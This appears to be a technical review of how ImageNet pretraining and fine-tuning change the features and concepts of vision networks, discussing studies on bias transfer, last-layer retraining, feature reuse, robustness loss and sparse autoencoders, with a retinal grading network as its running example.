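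Less artificial biases can also survive fine-tuning. In one experiment, the pretraining photographs often showed dogs with people but never cats with people. After fine-tuning on pictures of dogs and cats without people, the network was still highly sensitive to a person in the picture. In another, a network pretrained on faces had learned to associate men with "old" and women with "young". The association persisted after fine-tuning only on women, half of them young and half old. When the pretrained features were frozen, it persisted even after the researchers added equal numbers of young and old men to the fine-tuning data.

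The last experiment used ordinary ImageNet networks with no planted bias. These networks associate a chain-like pattern with the class "chain-link fence" and a yellow circle with "tennis ball". Salman and colleagues fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, which has neither class, then overlaid the pattern or the circle on the test images. The fine-tuned networks' predictions shifted heavily towards particular classes, while networks trained only on CIFAR-10 were largely unaffected. The chain pattern is a texture and the circle is closer to an object, so sensitivity to both kinds of cue can survive fine-tuning.

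A fine-tuned network's sensitivity to texture may therefore come from its ImageNet pretraining. If a fine-tuned retinal grader responded strongly to dots, researchers would need to compare it with a linear probe on the original network before attributing the response to fine-tuning. Sensitivity to a cue that is absent from the current retinal photographs doesn't affect accuracy on them, but it could become a problem if a new camera or clinic introduced the cue.

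*Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) is more optimistic. It confirms that fine-tuned networks can inherit biases, but finds that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data can correct them, often with a negligible loss of performance. This fits the yellow-square results for full fine-tuning. The outcome seems to depend on whether the target images contain the cue in a form that contradicts what the network learned earlier.

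### Retraining only the last layer

A network can also learn a shortcut during fine-tuning, and may then encode the intended feature without using it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* with Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell land birds from water birds. In the standard version, the background matches the bird in 95% of training images, so a network can use it as a shortcut.

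The table gives the worst-group accuracy of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 fine-tuned on several versions of the collection. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the network classifies worst.

| Fine-tuning images | Tested on natural backgrounds | Tested on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches half the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
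| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds scored 38.4% on its worst group, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the background was misleading it. But it was 94% accurate once the background was removed. It had learned to recognise the birds almost as well as the networks that had no shortcut to learn.

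The last row makes the 95% result harder to interpret. A network fine-tuned only on grey backgrounds did about as badly on natural ones as the network trained with the usual shortcut. It could not have learned the correlation from its fine-tuning images, so some of the difficulty may come from unfamiliar backgrounds or from associations learned on ImageNet. A drop in accuracy on natural backgrounds therefore doesn't by itself prove that fine-tuning taught the network a shortcut.

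Kirichenko and colleagues then discarded the head and trained a new one on the frozen features, using held-out images in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On celebrity photographs, where the task was to identify blond hair and the shortcut was gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Only the head changed in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from how it weighted the existing features.

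The bird features might have come from ImageNet, which includes many birds. But Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results in networks without pretraining, which they trained on images with an easy cue in the top half and a harder one in the bottom half. Some networks encoded the harder cue even when they relied completely on the easy one. The main exception was the most difficult pairing, handwritten digits above photographs of cars and trucks, in the case where the digit always predicted the answer.

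In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) later found that the method works mainly because of a better balance between groups, which takes away the shortcut's predictive value. When the held-out images had the same imbalance as the training images, a new head brought no improvement. The experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that held-out images help because the network hasn't already fitted its features to them.

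*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) points out that one feature can encode both the intended cue and the shortcut, so a new head must keep or lose both. It proposes retraining an attention layer that acts on the activation maps before the network averages them over positions. If a unit responds to birds and water in different parts of an image, this layer can give more weight to the part with the bird. A single label or head weight is too coarse for a unit with several meanings.

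Retraining the head can also shift reliance between texture and shape. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new head for an ImageNet ResNet-50 on images repainted in random styles, which raised shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0% but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1%. Using a mixture of repainted and ordinary images gave a shape bias of 30.6% and lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. The 12.6-point increase from repainted images alone is about as large as the smaller fall that Tu and colleagues measured in CLIP, so a change of that size in a fine-tuned network doesn't prove that its units have changed. However, training the whole network on repainted images has a much larger effect, so the features matter as well.

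### From a changed unit to a changed decision

None of these studies traces a change in a particular unit's concept label through to a change in the network's predictions. Kirichenko and colleagues changed the predictions but left the units as they were, and Elangovan and Ting measured maps without labelling units. Bau and colleagues switched off units in a scene network, but did not compare the network before and after fine-tuning. Each step has been studied somewhere in the literature, but no study seems to connect them all.

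For the retinal network, the experiment could go as follows:

1. Train a linear probe on the frozen ImageNet network and fully fine-tune a copy, both on the same grades.
2. Label the same layer in both networks and select the units that changed from an object to "dotted", excluding any whose label is unstable.
3. Make two versions of each test photograph, one with its microaneurysms intact and one with them painted over to match the surrounding retina.
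4. Grade both versions with the selected units working normally, then again with each unit fixed at its average activation.
5. Repeat the fourth step with equally active units whose labels did not change.

A cue's importance depends on which classes a network has to tell apart. *Rethinking the Image Feature Biases Exhibited by Deep CNN Models* (2021) weakened the texture of pigs in two classification tasks and found that accuracy on pigs fell further in one than in the other. Comparing an ImageNet classifier with a retinal grader would mix this effect with the effect of fine-tuning, so both networks need to use the same grades.

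The table shows three invented results for the fine-tuned network, as percentages of photographs that receive their original grade.

| What the selected units do | Dots visible, units on | Dots visible, units off | Dots erased, units on | Dots erased, units off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry information about the dots | 80 | 62 | 61 | 60 |
| Little, as other units carry the dots | 80 | 79 | 61 | 60 |
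| Carry information about something else | 80 | 65 | 78 | 63 |

The important number is how much more the units matter when the dots are visible. In the first row, it is (80 − 62) − (61 − 60), or 17 points. It is zero in the other two rows because the second network relies on dots without relying on these units, and the third relies on these units for something other than dots. The networks could differ in this way even if their label counts were identical.

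If the fine-tuned network gave the first result and the same units had no such effect in the linear probe, fine-tuning would have created a link between those units and the grade. The test with one artificial dot and a field of dots would still be needed to determine whether the units detect single lesions or dotted texture.

Microaneurysms can be the only difference between a healthy eye and the mildest grade of disease, so erasing them may change the correct grade. The table therefore counts agreement with the original grade instead of errors. Accuracy with the microaneurysms erased must also stay well above chance, or switching off the units could not lower it further and the 17 points would mean nothing. Because some units can compensate for the loss of others, researchers should switch them off in groups of increasing size as well as one by one.

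Researchers could check the whole procedure by planting a cue in the training photographs. They could stamp a small dotted patch on most of the severe cases in one copy of the training set, and on a random selection of photographs in another. A network trained on the first copy should learn to rely on the patch, while one trained on the second should not. If the procedure failed to find units that respond to the patch in the first network, its failure to find units for microaneurysms would be very weak evidence that there are none.

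## What the changes mean for transfer

Knowing exactly which units a retinal network depends on would not show what ImageNet pretraining had contributed. The network might have kept a dot detector it learned on ImageNet, or it might have learned to detect dots during fine-tuning, with pretraining only making this easier.

### Two accounts of why pretraining helps

According to the feature-reuse account, pretraining helps because the target task can use features the network already has. If so, units with concepts useful for the target task should keep them during fine-tuning, while other units can change. Pretraining should also help more when the source and target images look alike.

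In the other account, pretraining helps by giving optimisation a good starting point. Pretrained weights have sizes that suit gradient descent, and a good solution to the target task may be close to them, whatever the units detect. A network could then lose most of its concepts and still benefit from pretraining.

Losing the dog detectors in a retinal network, where they are no use for grading, is consistent with both accounts. The accounts differ on features that the target task could use, and on whether pretraining would still help if someone destroyed the features but kept the sizes of the weights. The main experiments on these questions date from 2014 to 2020 and mostly used older convolutional networks.

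### Copying layers between networks

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) randomly split the 1,000 ImageNet classes into two groups of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 images each. They trained an AlexNet on group A, copied its first few layers into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on group B from random weights. If the new network did as well as one trained entirely on B, the copied features must have been general enough for both groups.

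In a control experiment, the frozen layers came from a network already trained on task B, so any loss of accuracy could not be due to a change of task.

| Layers copied and frozen | Copied from group A | Copied from group B | Main cause of the loss from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 or 2 | Almost no loss | No loss | – |
| Up to 3, 4 or 5 | Slight loss at 3, larger at 4 and 5 | Loss, worst at 4 and 5 | New upper layers fit poorly with the frozen ones |
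| Up to 6 or 7 | Clear loss | Almost no loss | Features too specialised for group A |

The losses in the control were surprising. Units in neighbouring layers evidently come to depend on each other during training, and the upper layers could not relearn these dependencies while the lower ones stayed frozen. Yosinski and colleagues call this fragile co-adaptation. It is another reason why a unit's concept can change during fine-tuning, even if the target task could have used the old one.

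The near-perfect transfer of the first two layers is strong evidence for feature reuse, because those layers were frozen and so couldn't help merely by being a good starting point for training. Transfer also worked better between similar tasks, as we would expect if features are reused. Copying seven layers lowered accuracy by 25% when one group contained man-made things and the other natural ones, compared with 8% when the groups were split at random. Random filters did far worse than features from either a similar or a dissimilar task.

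Yosinski and colleagues then let the copied layers train too. Networks that started with at least five layers from A ended up 2.1% more accurate on B than networks trained only on B. They were also 1.7% more accurate than controls that had trained for just as long but only on B. The benefit of training on group A therefore lasted through 450,000 further training steps. This result fits either account, since the further training could have preserved useful features or just started from good weights.

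### Weight scale and retinal photographs

In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) tested the two accounts on medical images, including about 250,000 retinal photographs used to train networks to detect diabetic retinopathy severe enough to need a specialist. They describe such tasks as a search for variations in local texture and give the small red dots of microaneurysms as an example, so "texture" and "small object" overlap in this study too.

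One of their tests kept the scale of the pretrained weights but destroyed the learned features. For each layer, they drew new random weights from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the pretrained weights. The table shows the AUROC of a ResNet-50 trained from each starting point.

| Training photographs | Ordinary random weights | Random weights with pretrained scale | Pretrained weights |
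|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.922 | – | 0.946 |
| 10,000 | 0.933 | 0.944 | 0.948 |
| 50,000 | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.957 |
| 100,000 | 0.959 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| About 250,000 | 0.964 | – | 0.967 |

With 10,000 photographs, the scale of the weights alone accounted for nearly three quarters of the gain from pretraining (0.011 of 0.015). With 100,000, all three networks performed almost equally well. The pretrained scale also made training much faster on both retinal photographs and chest X-rays, which supports the starting-point account.

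The pretrained features still helped somewhat. Raghu and colleagues copied the pretrained weights into only the lowest layers and started the rest at random. Copying the first layer sped up training the most, and higher layers added progressively less. But hand-made striped filters in the first layer worked as well as the pretrained ones, so a network may only need edge detectors of some kind, not the particular ones it learned on ImageNet.

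Similarity scores also suggested reuse in the lowest layers. Raghu and colleagues compared layers before and after training using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the mixtures of units in two layers that correlate most strongly. Pretrained networks stayed clearly closer to their starting state than networks trained from random weights did, but only in the lowest two layers or stages.

That comparison with random weights is essential because the first layer of the ResNet-50 changed little during training even when it started from random weights, with no useful features to preserve. High similarity between a layer before and after fine-tuning may therefore mean only that the network is larger than its task requires. This also applies to the CKA scores of early layers in other studies, few of which report the same control.

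Smaller networks changed more. In one with four convolutional layers, fine-tuning erased some of the striped edge detectors in the pretrained first layer, and the network didn't learn such detectors when it started from random weights. Its AUROC was 0.958 with pretraining and 0.957 without. So fine-tuning can remove even the simplest and most general features if the task doesn't require them, without measurably reducing performance.

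*Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (2021) interprets these experiments as a sign that the mismatch between natural and medical images inhibits transfer. That may be right, but network size also matters. With 5,000 photographs, pretraining raised the ResNet-50's score by 0.024, but the scores of two networks about a third its size by only 0.003 and 0.001.

The finding that pretraining hardly helps on retinal photographs is best treated as a result about convolutional networks with plenty of data. In the 2025 comparison by Isztl and colleagues, ImageNet weights raised a vision transformer's accuracy on five-grade retinopathy by 24 percentage points, even with more than 140,000 photographs. Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks, so they probably gain more from pretraining. The measures also differ, and five-grade accuracy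 can reveal differences that a yes-or-no AUROC hides.

### Shuffled images

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) made features useless by changing the images instead of destroying the features in the network. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on 50,000 images from each of four collections (photographs of objects, clipart, quick line drawings and chest X-rays) and compared it with the same network trained from random weights.

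They then cut the target images into square blocks and shuffled the blocks. Large blocks keep parts of objects intact, while small ones keep only small patches of texture. Shuffling single pixels keeps their values but not their arrangement, so a detector for dogs, wheels or stripes can't help.

On intact clipart, the pretrained network reached 74.3% accuracy and the network without pretraining reached 57.9%, so 22% of the pretrained network's accuracy depended on pretraining. As the blocks got smaller, this share fell for clipart and photographs, as the reuse account predicts. The line drawings, which look least like ImageNet photographs, showed no such decline, so some of the benefit of pretraining on them must have come from something other than recognisable features.

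Training speed supported the starting-point account more clearly. Shuffling drastically slowed the training of networks with random weights but had much less effect on pretrained ones, even with one-pixel blocks. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute this to "low-level statistics", because only the pixel values remain in such images. But the pretrained network also had weights of a suitable scale, which Raghu and colleagues had already linked to faster training, and the shuffling experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

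Neyshabur and colleagues also fine-tuned networks from earlier stages of ImageNet training and found that speed and accuracy did not always improve together. The gain in speed levelled off after about 10 passes through ImageNet. The gain in final accuracy levelled off at about the same point on line drawings, but kept growing until about 60 passes on photographs and clipart. A short period of pretraining may be enough for a good starting point, while features that help with similar images take longer to learn.

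### Shared basins

The loss can be pictured as a landscape with one position for every possible setting of the weights, where lower ground means fewer errors. A basin is a region of low ground. To test whether two trained networks lie in the same basin, researchers mix their weights:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two networks, and λ runs from 0 to 1. If every mixture performs well, there is no barrier between the networks. If performance collapses partway, the networks lie in different basins.

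Neyshabur and colleagues found no drop in performance when they mixed the weights of two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, and some of the mixtures did slightly better than either network. Performance dropped clearly when they mixed networks trained from random weights, even when both started from the same random weights. Mixing networks fine-tuned on different collections, such as clipart and photographs, also improved performance.

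Fine-tuning therefore seems to adjust the pretrained solution rather than replace it with an unrelated one. This supports comparing channel 15 before and after fine-tuning, although the channel may represent a different concept afterwards. The table gives the CKA scores that Neyshabur and colleagues report for the first layer and the four later stages of the network.

| Networks compared | First layer | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
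|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained and fine-tuned on X-rays | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Two fine-tuned on X-rays | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned on clipart | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Two fine-tuned on clipart | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

After fine-tuning on X-rays, stage 4 had almost nothing in common with its pretrained state, although the network had not crossed a barrier. After fine-tuning on clipart, where the task is still to recognise objects, stage 4 kept a score of 0.50. We would expect this from feature reuse if object concepts survive when the new task needs them. Khan and colleagues labelled the units of the same stage in their retinal network.

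The rest of the table fits that explanation less well. The early stages changed more on clipart than on X-rays, and in stage 4 the two clipart networks resembled each other less than they resembled the pretrained network.

Neyshabur and colleagues tested which changes a fine-tuned network needed by returning one part at a time to its starting weights and measuring how much performance fell. It generally fell more for parts nearer the output, so the changes in late layers are at least partly useful.

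### How fine-tuning distorts features

Pretrained features can be useful and still suffer during fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues explain how with a linear network, and a version with two inputs is enough to show the mechanism. The network computes one feature and multiplies it by a head v:

f(x) = v · (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

Suppose the correct answer is always 2x₁ + 2x₂, and pretraining has produced a perfect feature with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the network only needs a head of 2. The new head starts at 1, and in the training images x₁ varies but x₂ is always zero.

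A linear probe raises v to 2, which makes the network correct on the training images. It leaves the feature unchanged, so the network is also correct on new images in which x₂ varies.

Full fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together. Each step changes b₁ in proportion to error × v × x₁, and v in proportion to error × b₁ × x₁. Because both start at 1, they receive equal updates and end at √2, or about 1.41. Their product is 2, so the network's outputs on the training images are again correct. But x₂ is always zero in training, so b₂ stays at 1. On a new image, the network multiplies x₂ by v × b₂, which is about 1.41 instead of the correct 2.

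Now suppose the developer trains the head first and then fine-tunes everything. The head reaches 2 before the feature can change. The error is then zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing and the network stays correct on both inputs. With imperfect features some error would remain, but fine-tuning would tend to change the feature less than it would with a random head.

The example also suggests how a unit could lose an object label without losing its response to objects. If x₁ measures dots and x₂ measures the outline of a dog, the unit responds equally to both before fine-tuning. Afterwards it responds more to dots, but its response to dogs is unchanged. Its top images might now all be dotted, in which case a labelling method would change its label from "dog" to "dotted".

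Kumar and colleagues proved that full fine-tuning of such networks leaves an error on unfamiliar inputs that depends on how far the head starts from its best value. They then tested deep networks on ten pairs of training and test sets. In one pair, the training images of bears showed black bears and sloth bears, while the test images showed brown bears and polar bears.

| Method | Average accuracy on familiar images | Average accuracy on shifted images |
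|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning did worse than the probe on eight of the ten shifted collections. The two exceptions closely resembled the training images. Using the shifted images to choose the best point to stop fine-tuning narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Deep networks match the linear example only in part. On the animal collection that included the bears, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. Familiar images' features moved more, as the theory predicts, but in the linear example the feature for x₂ does not move at all. Training the head first cut both distances to about 0.001.

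Head-first training would therefore be a useful comparison for the retinal network. If a network trained this way kept its object units and graded equally well, then learning to grade did not require losing them, and the random head would be a more likely cause of the loss.

### Large pretraining sets and lost robustness

Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, found much larger losses on shifted images. They collected eight variants of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons, paintings, objects from unusual viewpoints and corrupted photographs. They fine-tuned a network on one variant, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this for all eight. The robustness score for fine-tuning on variant i is the average change in accuracy:

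RIᵢ = (1/7) Σⱼ (accuracy on j after fine-tuning − accuracy on j before)

The table shows this score, averaged over all eight variants, for base-sized vision transformers. Each had trained on ImageNet's labels before the test began.

| First pretraining collection | Full fine-tuning | Head only | Head first, then everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | +1.3 | +0.7 | +2.3 |
| ImageNet, full collection | −5.5 | −0.3 | −2.6 |
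| OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs | −38.0 | −2.0 | −36.9 |
| LAION-2B, two billion image-text pairs | −38.1 | −2.0 | −37.1 |

Before fine-tuning, the LAION-2B network was the most robust on most of the variants, but afterwards it did worse than the network that had seen only ImageNet. Training the head first barely helped, in sharp contrast to the results of Kumar and colleagues. One reason may be that these networks already had a trained ImageNet head, so there was no random head to distort the pretrained features. If so, the collapse in robustness must have another cause.

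The table can't show that the size of the collection is responsible, because the models trained on the two larger collections also used CLIP's training method. A comparison among CLIP models is better evidence. Models trained on 100 million, 400 million and two billion pairs from the LAION project scored −7.3, −23.8 and −33.0. All three used the same kind of training and a similar transformer with larger patches.

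The size of the collapse depends heavily on the training settings. After switching to the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B network lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1. The two networks pretrained on image-text pairs were still the least robust, but it would be a large overstatement to say that large models lose their robustness. A study of concept change that used only one learning rate could be misleading in the same way.

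Hwang and colleagues also tested whether unfamiliar styles caused the loss. They fine-tuned the networks on ordinary photographs from the ImageNet validation set, whose classes and style the networks had already learned. The LAION-2B network's accuracy still fell from 55.4% to 23.4% on sketches, and from 41.5% to 12.6% on a set of difficult natural photographs. So a large loss can occur without a new task or an unfamiliar style, and it can affect textured photographs as well as sketches. Fine-tuning on too few images was a major factor.

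CKA similarities showed that deeper layers generally changed more when the networks were fine-tuned on ImageNet-R, a dataset of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. The two networks pretrained on image-text pairs also changed considerably in their earlier layers. The change was especially large in one layer of the sixth block, yet freezing that layer worsened the LAION-2B network's average score from −38.1 to −50.1. A large change in CKA similarity may therefore result from a problem elsewhere in the network, or even compensate for it.

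### Classes that seem forgotten

A network that stops predicting a class may still have the features for it. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) took classifiers trained to recognise many classes and fine-tuned them on about half of those classes in a new style, such as sketches. They kept the outputs for the other half, the absent classes, and tested the networks on all the classes in the new style.

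Average accuracy on sketches and other renditions of ImageNet classes rose from 23.5% to 81.3% for the classes included in fine-tuning, but fell from 23.8% to 3.5% for the classes left out, which looks like forgetting.

Mai and colleagues tested the features without the head by averaging the features of some held-out images from each class, then assigning every test image to the class with the nearest average. By this measure, fine-tuning improved the features even for classes absent from its training data, raising accuracy on them from 32.5% to 50.5%.

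The problem was that the output scores for classes absent from fine-tuning were too low relative to those for trained classes. Suppose a fine-tuned network is given a sketch of a violin and scores "violin" 5, "piano" 3 and "dog" 8, where only "dog" is a trained class. The network predicts "dog", although it still ranks "violin" above "piano". Adding 4 to the score of every absent class raises "violin" to 9 and "piano" to 7, while "dog" stays at 8, so the prediction becomes "violin".

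The size of this correction, called γ, involves a compromise, because a large value makes the network choose absent classes too often.

| Network and correction | Trained classes | Absent classes |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.5% | 23.8% |
| Fine-tuned, no correction | 81.3% | 3.5% |
| γ from the average gap in scores | 80.3% | 30.5% |
| γ from treating some trained classes as absent | 60.1% | 54.0% |
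| Best γ, chosen with the test images | 73.6% | 47.6% |
| Fine-tuned on all the classes | 72.4% | 69.8% |

Both practical corrections raised accuracy on the absent classes above its original level. But even with the best γ, accuracy remained well below that of a network trained on all the classes, so calibration doesn't replace the missing examples.

Mai and colleagues explain the improved features with another linear network. After one training step, the features z of an image x become

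z − (η/N) Σᵢ gᵢ (xᵢ · x)

where η is the learning rate, N is the number of training images in the step, and gᵢ is the gradient for the features of training image xᵢ. The product xᵢ · x is large when the two images are similar, so an absent class moves with the trained images it most resembles. If both are sketches, learning to interpret sketched dogs can also help with sketched violins.

The same formula explains the distortion that Kumar and colleagues describe. When an image is orthogonal to all the training images, every product in the formula is zero, so fine-tuning doesn't change the image's features. But the head adapts to the training images' features, which do change. Whether fine-tuning helps or harms performance on other images depends largely on what they share with the training images.

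The improvement was smaller when there were very few trained classes, or when they were all dogs or other animals and the absent ones included televisions and trucks. Adam and similar optimisers could damage the features at high learning rates. Calibration can't explain the collapse that Hwang and colleagues found after fine-tuning on the ImageNet validation set, because that set includes all 1,000 classes.

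It is still unclear whether fine-tuning on retinal images erases the concepts a network loses or leaves them in its features unused. Mai and colleagues tested the classes absent from fine-tuning in the new style, not in the original photographs, and calibration can't be applied to a retinal grader whose developer has discarded the ImageNet outputs it would correct. Researchers could instead train a linear probe on frozen features from one layer of the grader to recognise dogs in ImageNet photographs. If the probe did nearly as well as one trained on the original network, the features would still contain the information, even if no unit was still labelled "dog". If it did no better than a probe on a network with random weights, fine-tuning would have erased the information from that layer.

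### Sparse features before and after adaptation

A probe tests one chosen concept at a time, whereas a sparse autoencoder can compare thousands of features without a list of concepts. In a common design, it turns a layer's activations h into a longer list of features

z = max(0, Wh + b)

and then rebuilds h from z. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and also the total activity in z, which keeps z sparse.

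Researchers can study adaptation by training the autoencoder on the original model and then feeding it activations from both the original and the adapted model, so that each feature has the same definition in both. If pictures of Persian cats activate the same features before and after adaptation, the adapted model is reusing them. If the features are the same but different classes depend on them, adaptation has connected existing concepts to different outputs.

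*Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) applies sparse autoencoders to CLIP and to MaPLe, which adapts CLIP by training additional prompt vectors for its image and text encoders. The "selective remapping" in the title refers to changes in how the model uses visual concepts, which is closer to reusing features than to replacing them wholesale. But MaPLe keeps CLIP's original weights frozen, so it can change a unit's activations only by changing the unit's inputs. This makes reuse much more likely than in a network where fine-tuning can change every weight.

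The 2026 study that used sparse features to guide CLIP's fine-tuning has a similar limitation, because its training penalised changes to the features. Neither result necessarily holds for ordinary fine-tuning on retinal photographs.

An autoencoder trained only on the original model also has no features for concepts that first appear during fine-tuning. If fine-tuning created a detector for microaneurysms, the autoencoder would represent it with its old features, much as Broden's labels would describe it as "dotted". The new detector would show up mainly as a larger error in the rebuilt activations. Researchers could look for it by training a second autoencoder on the fine-tuned network and checking which of its features have no close match in the first. They would also need to train two autoencoders on the same network, because different random starts can produce different features even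 when the network has not changed.
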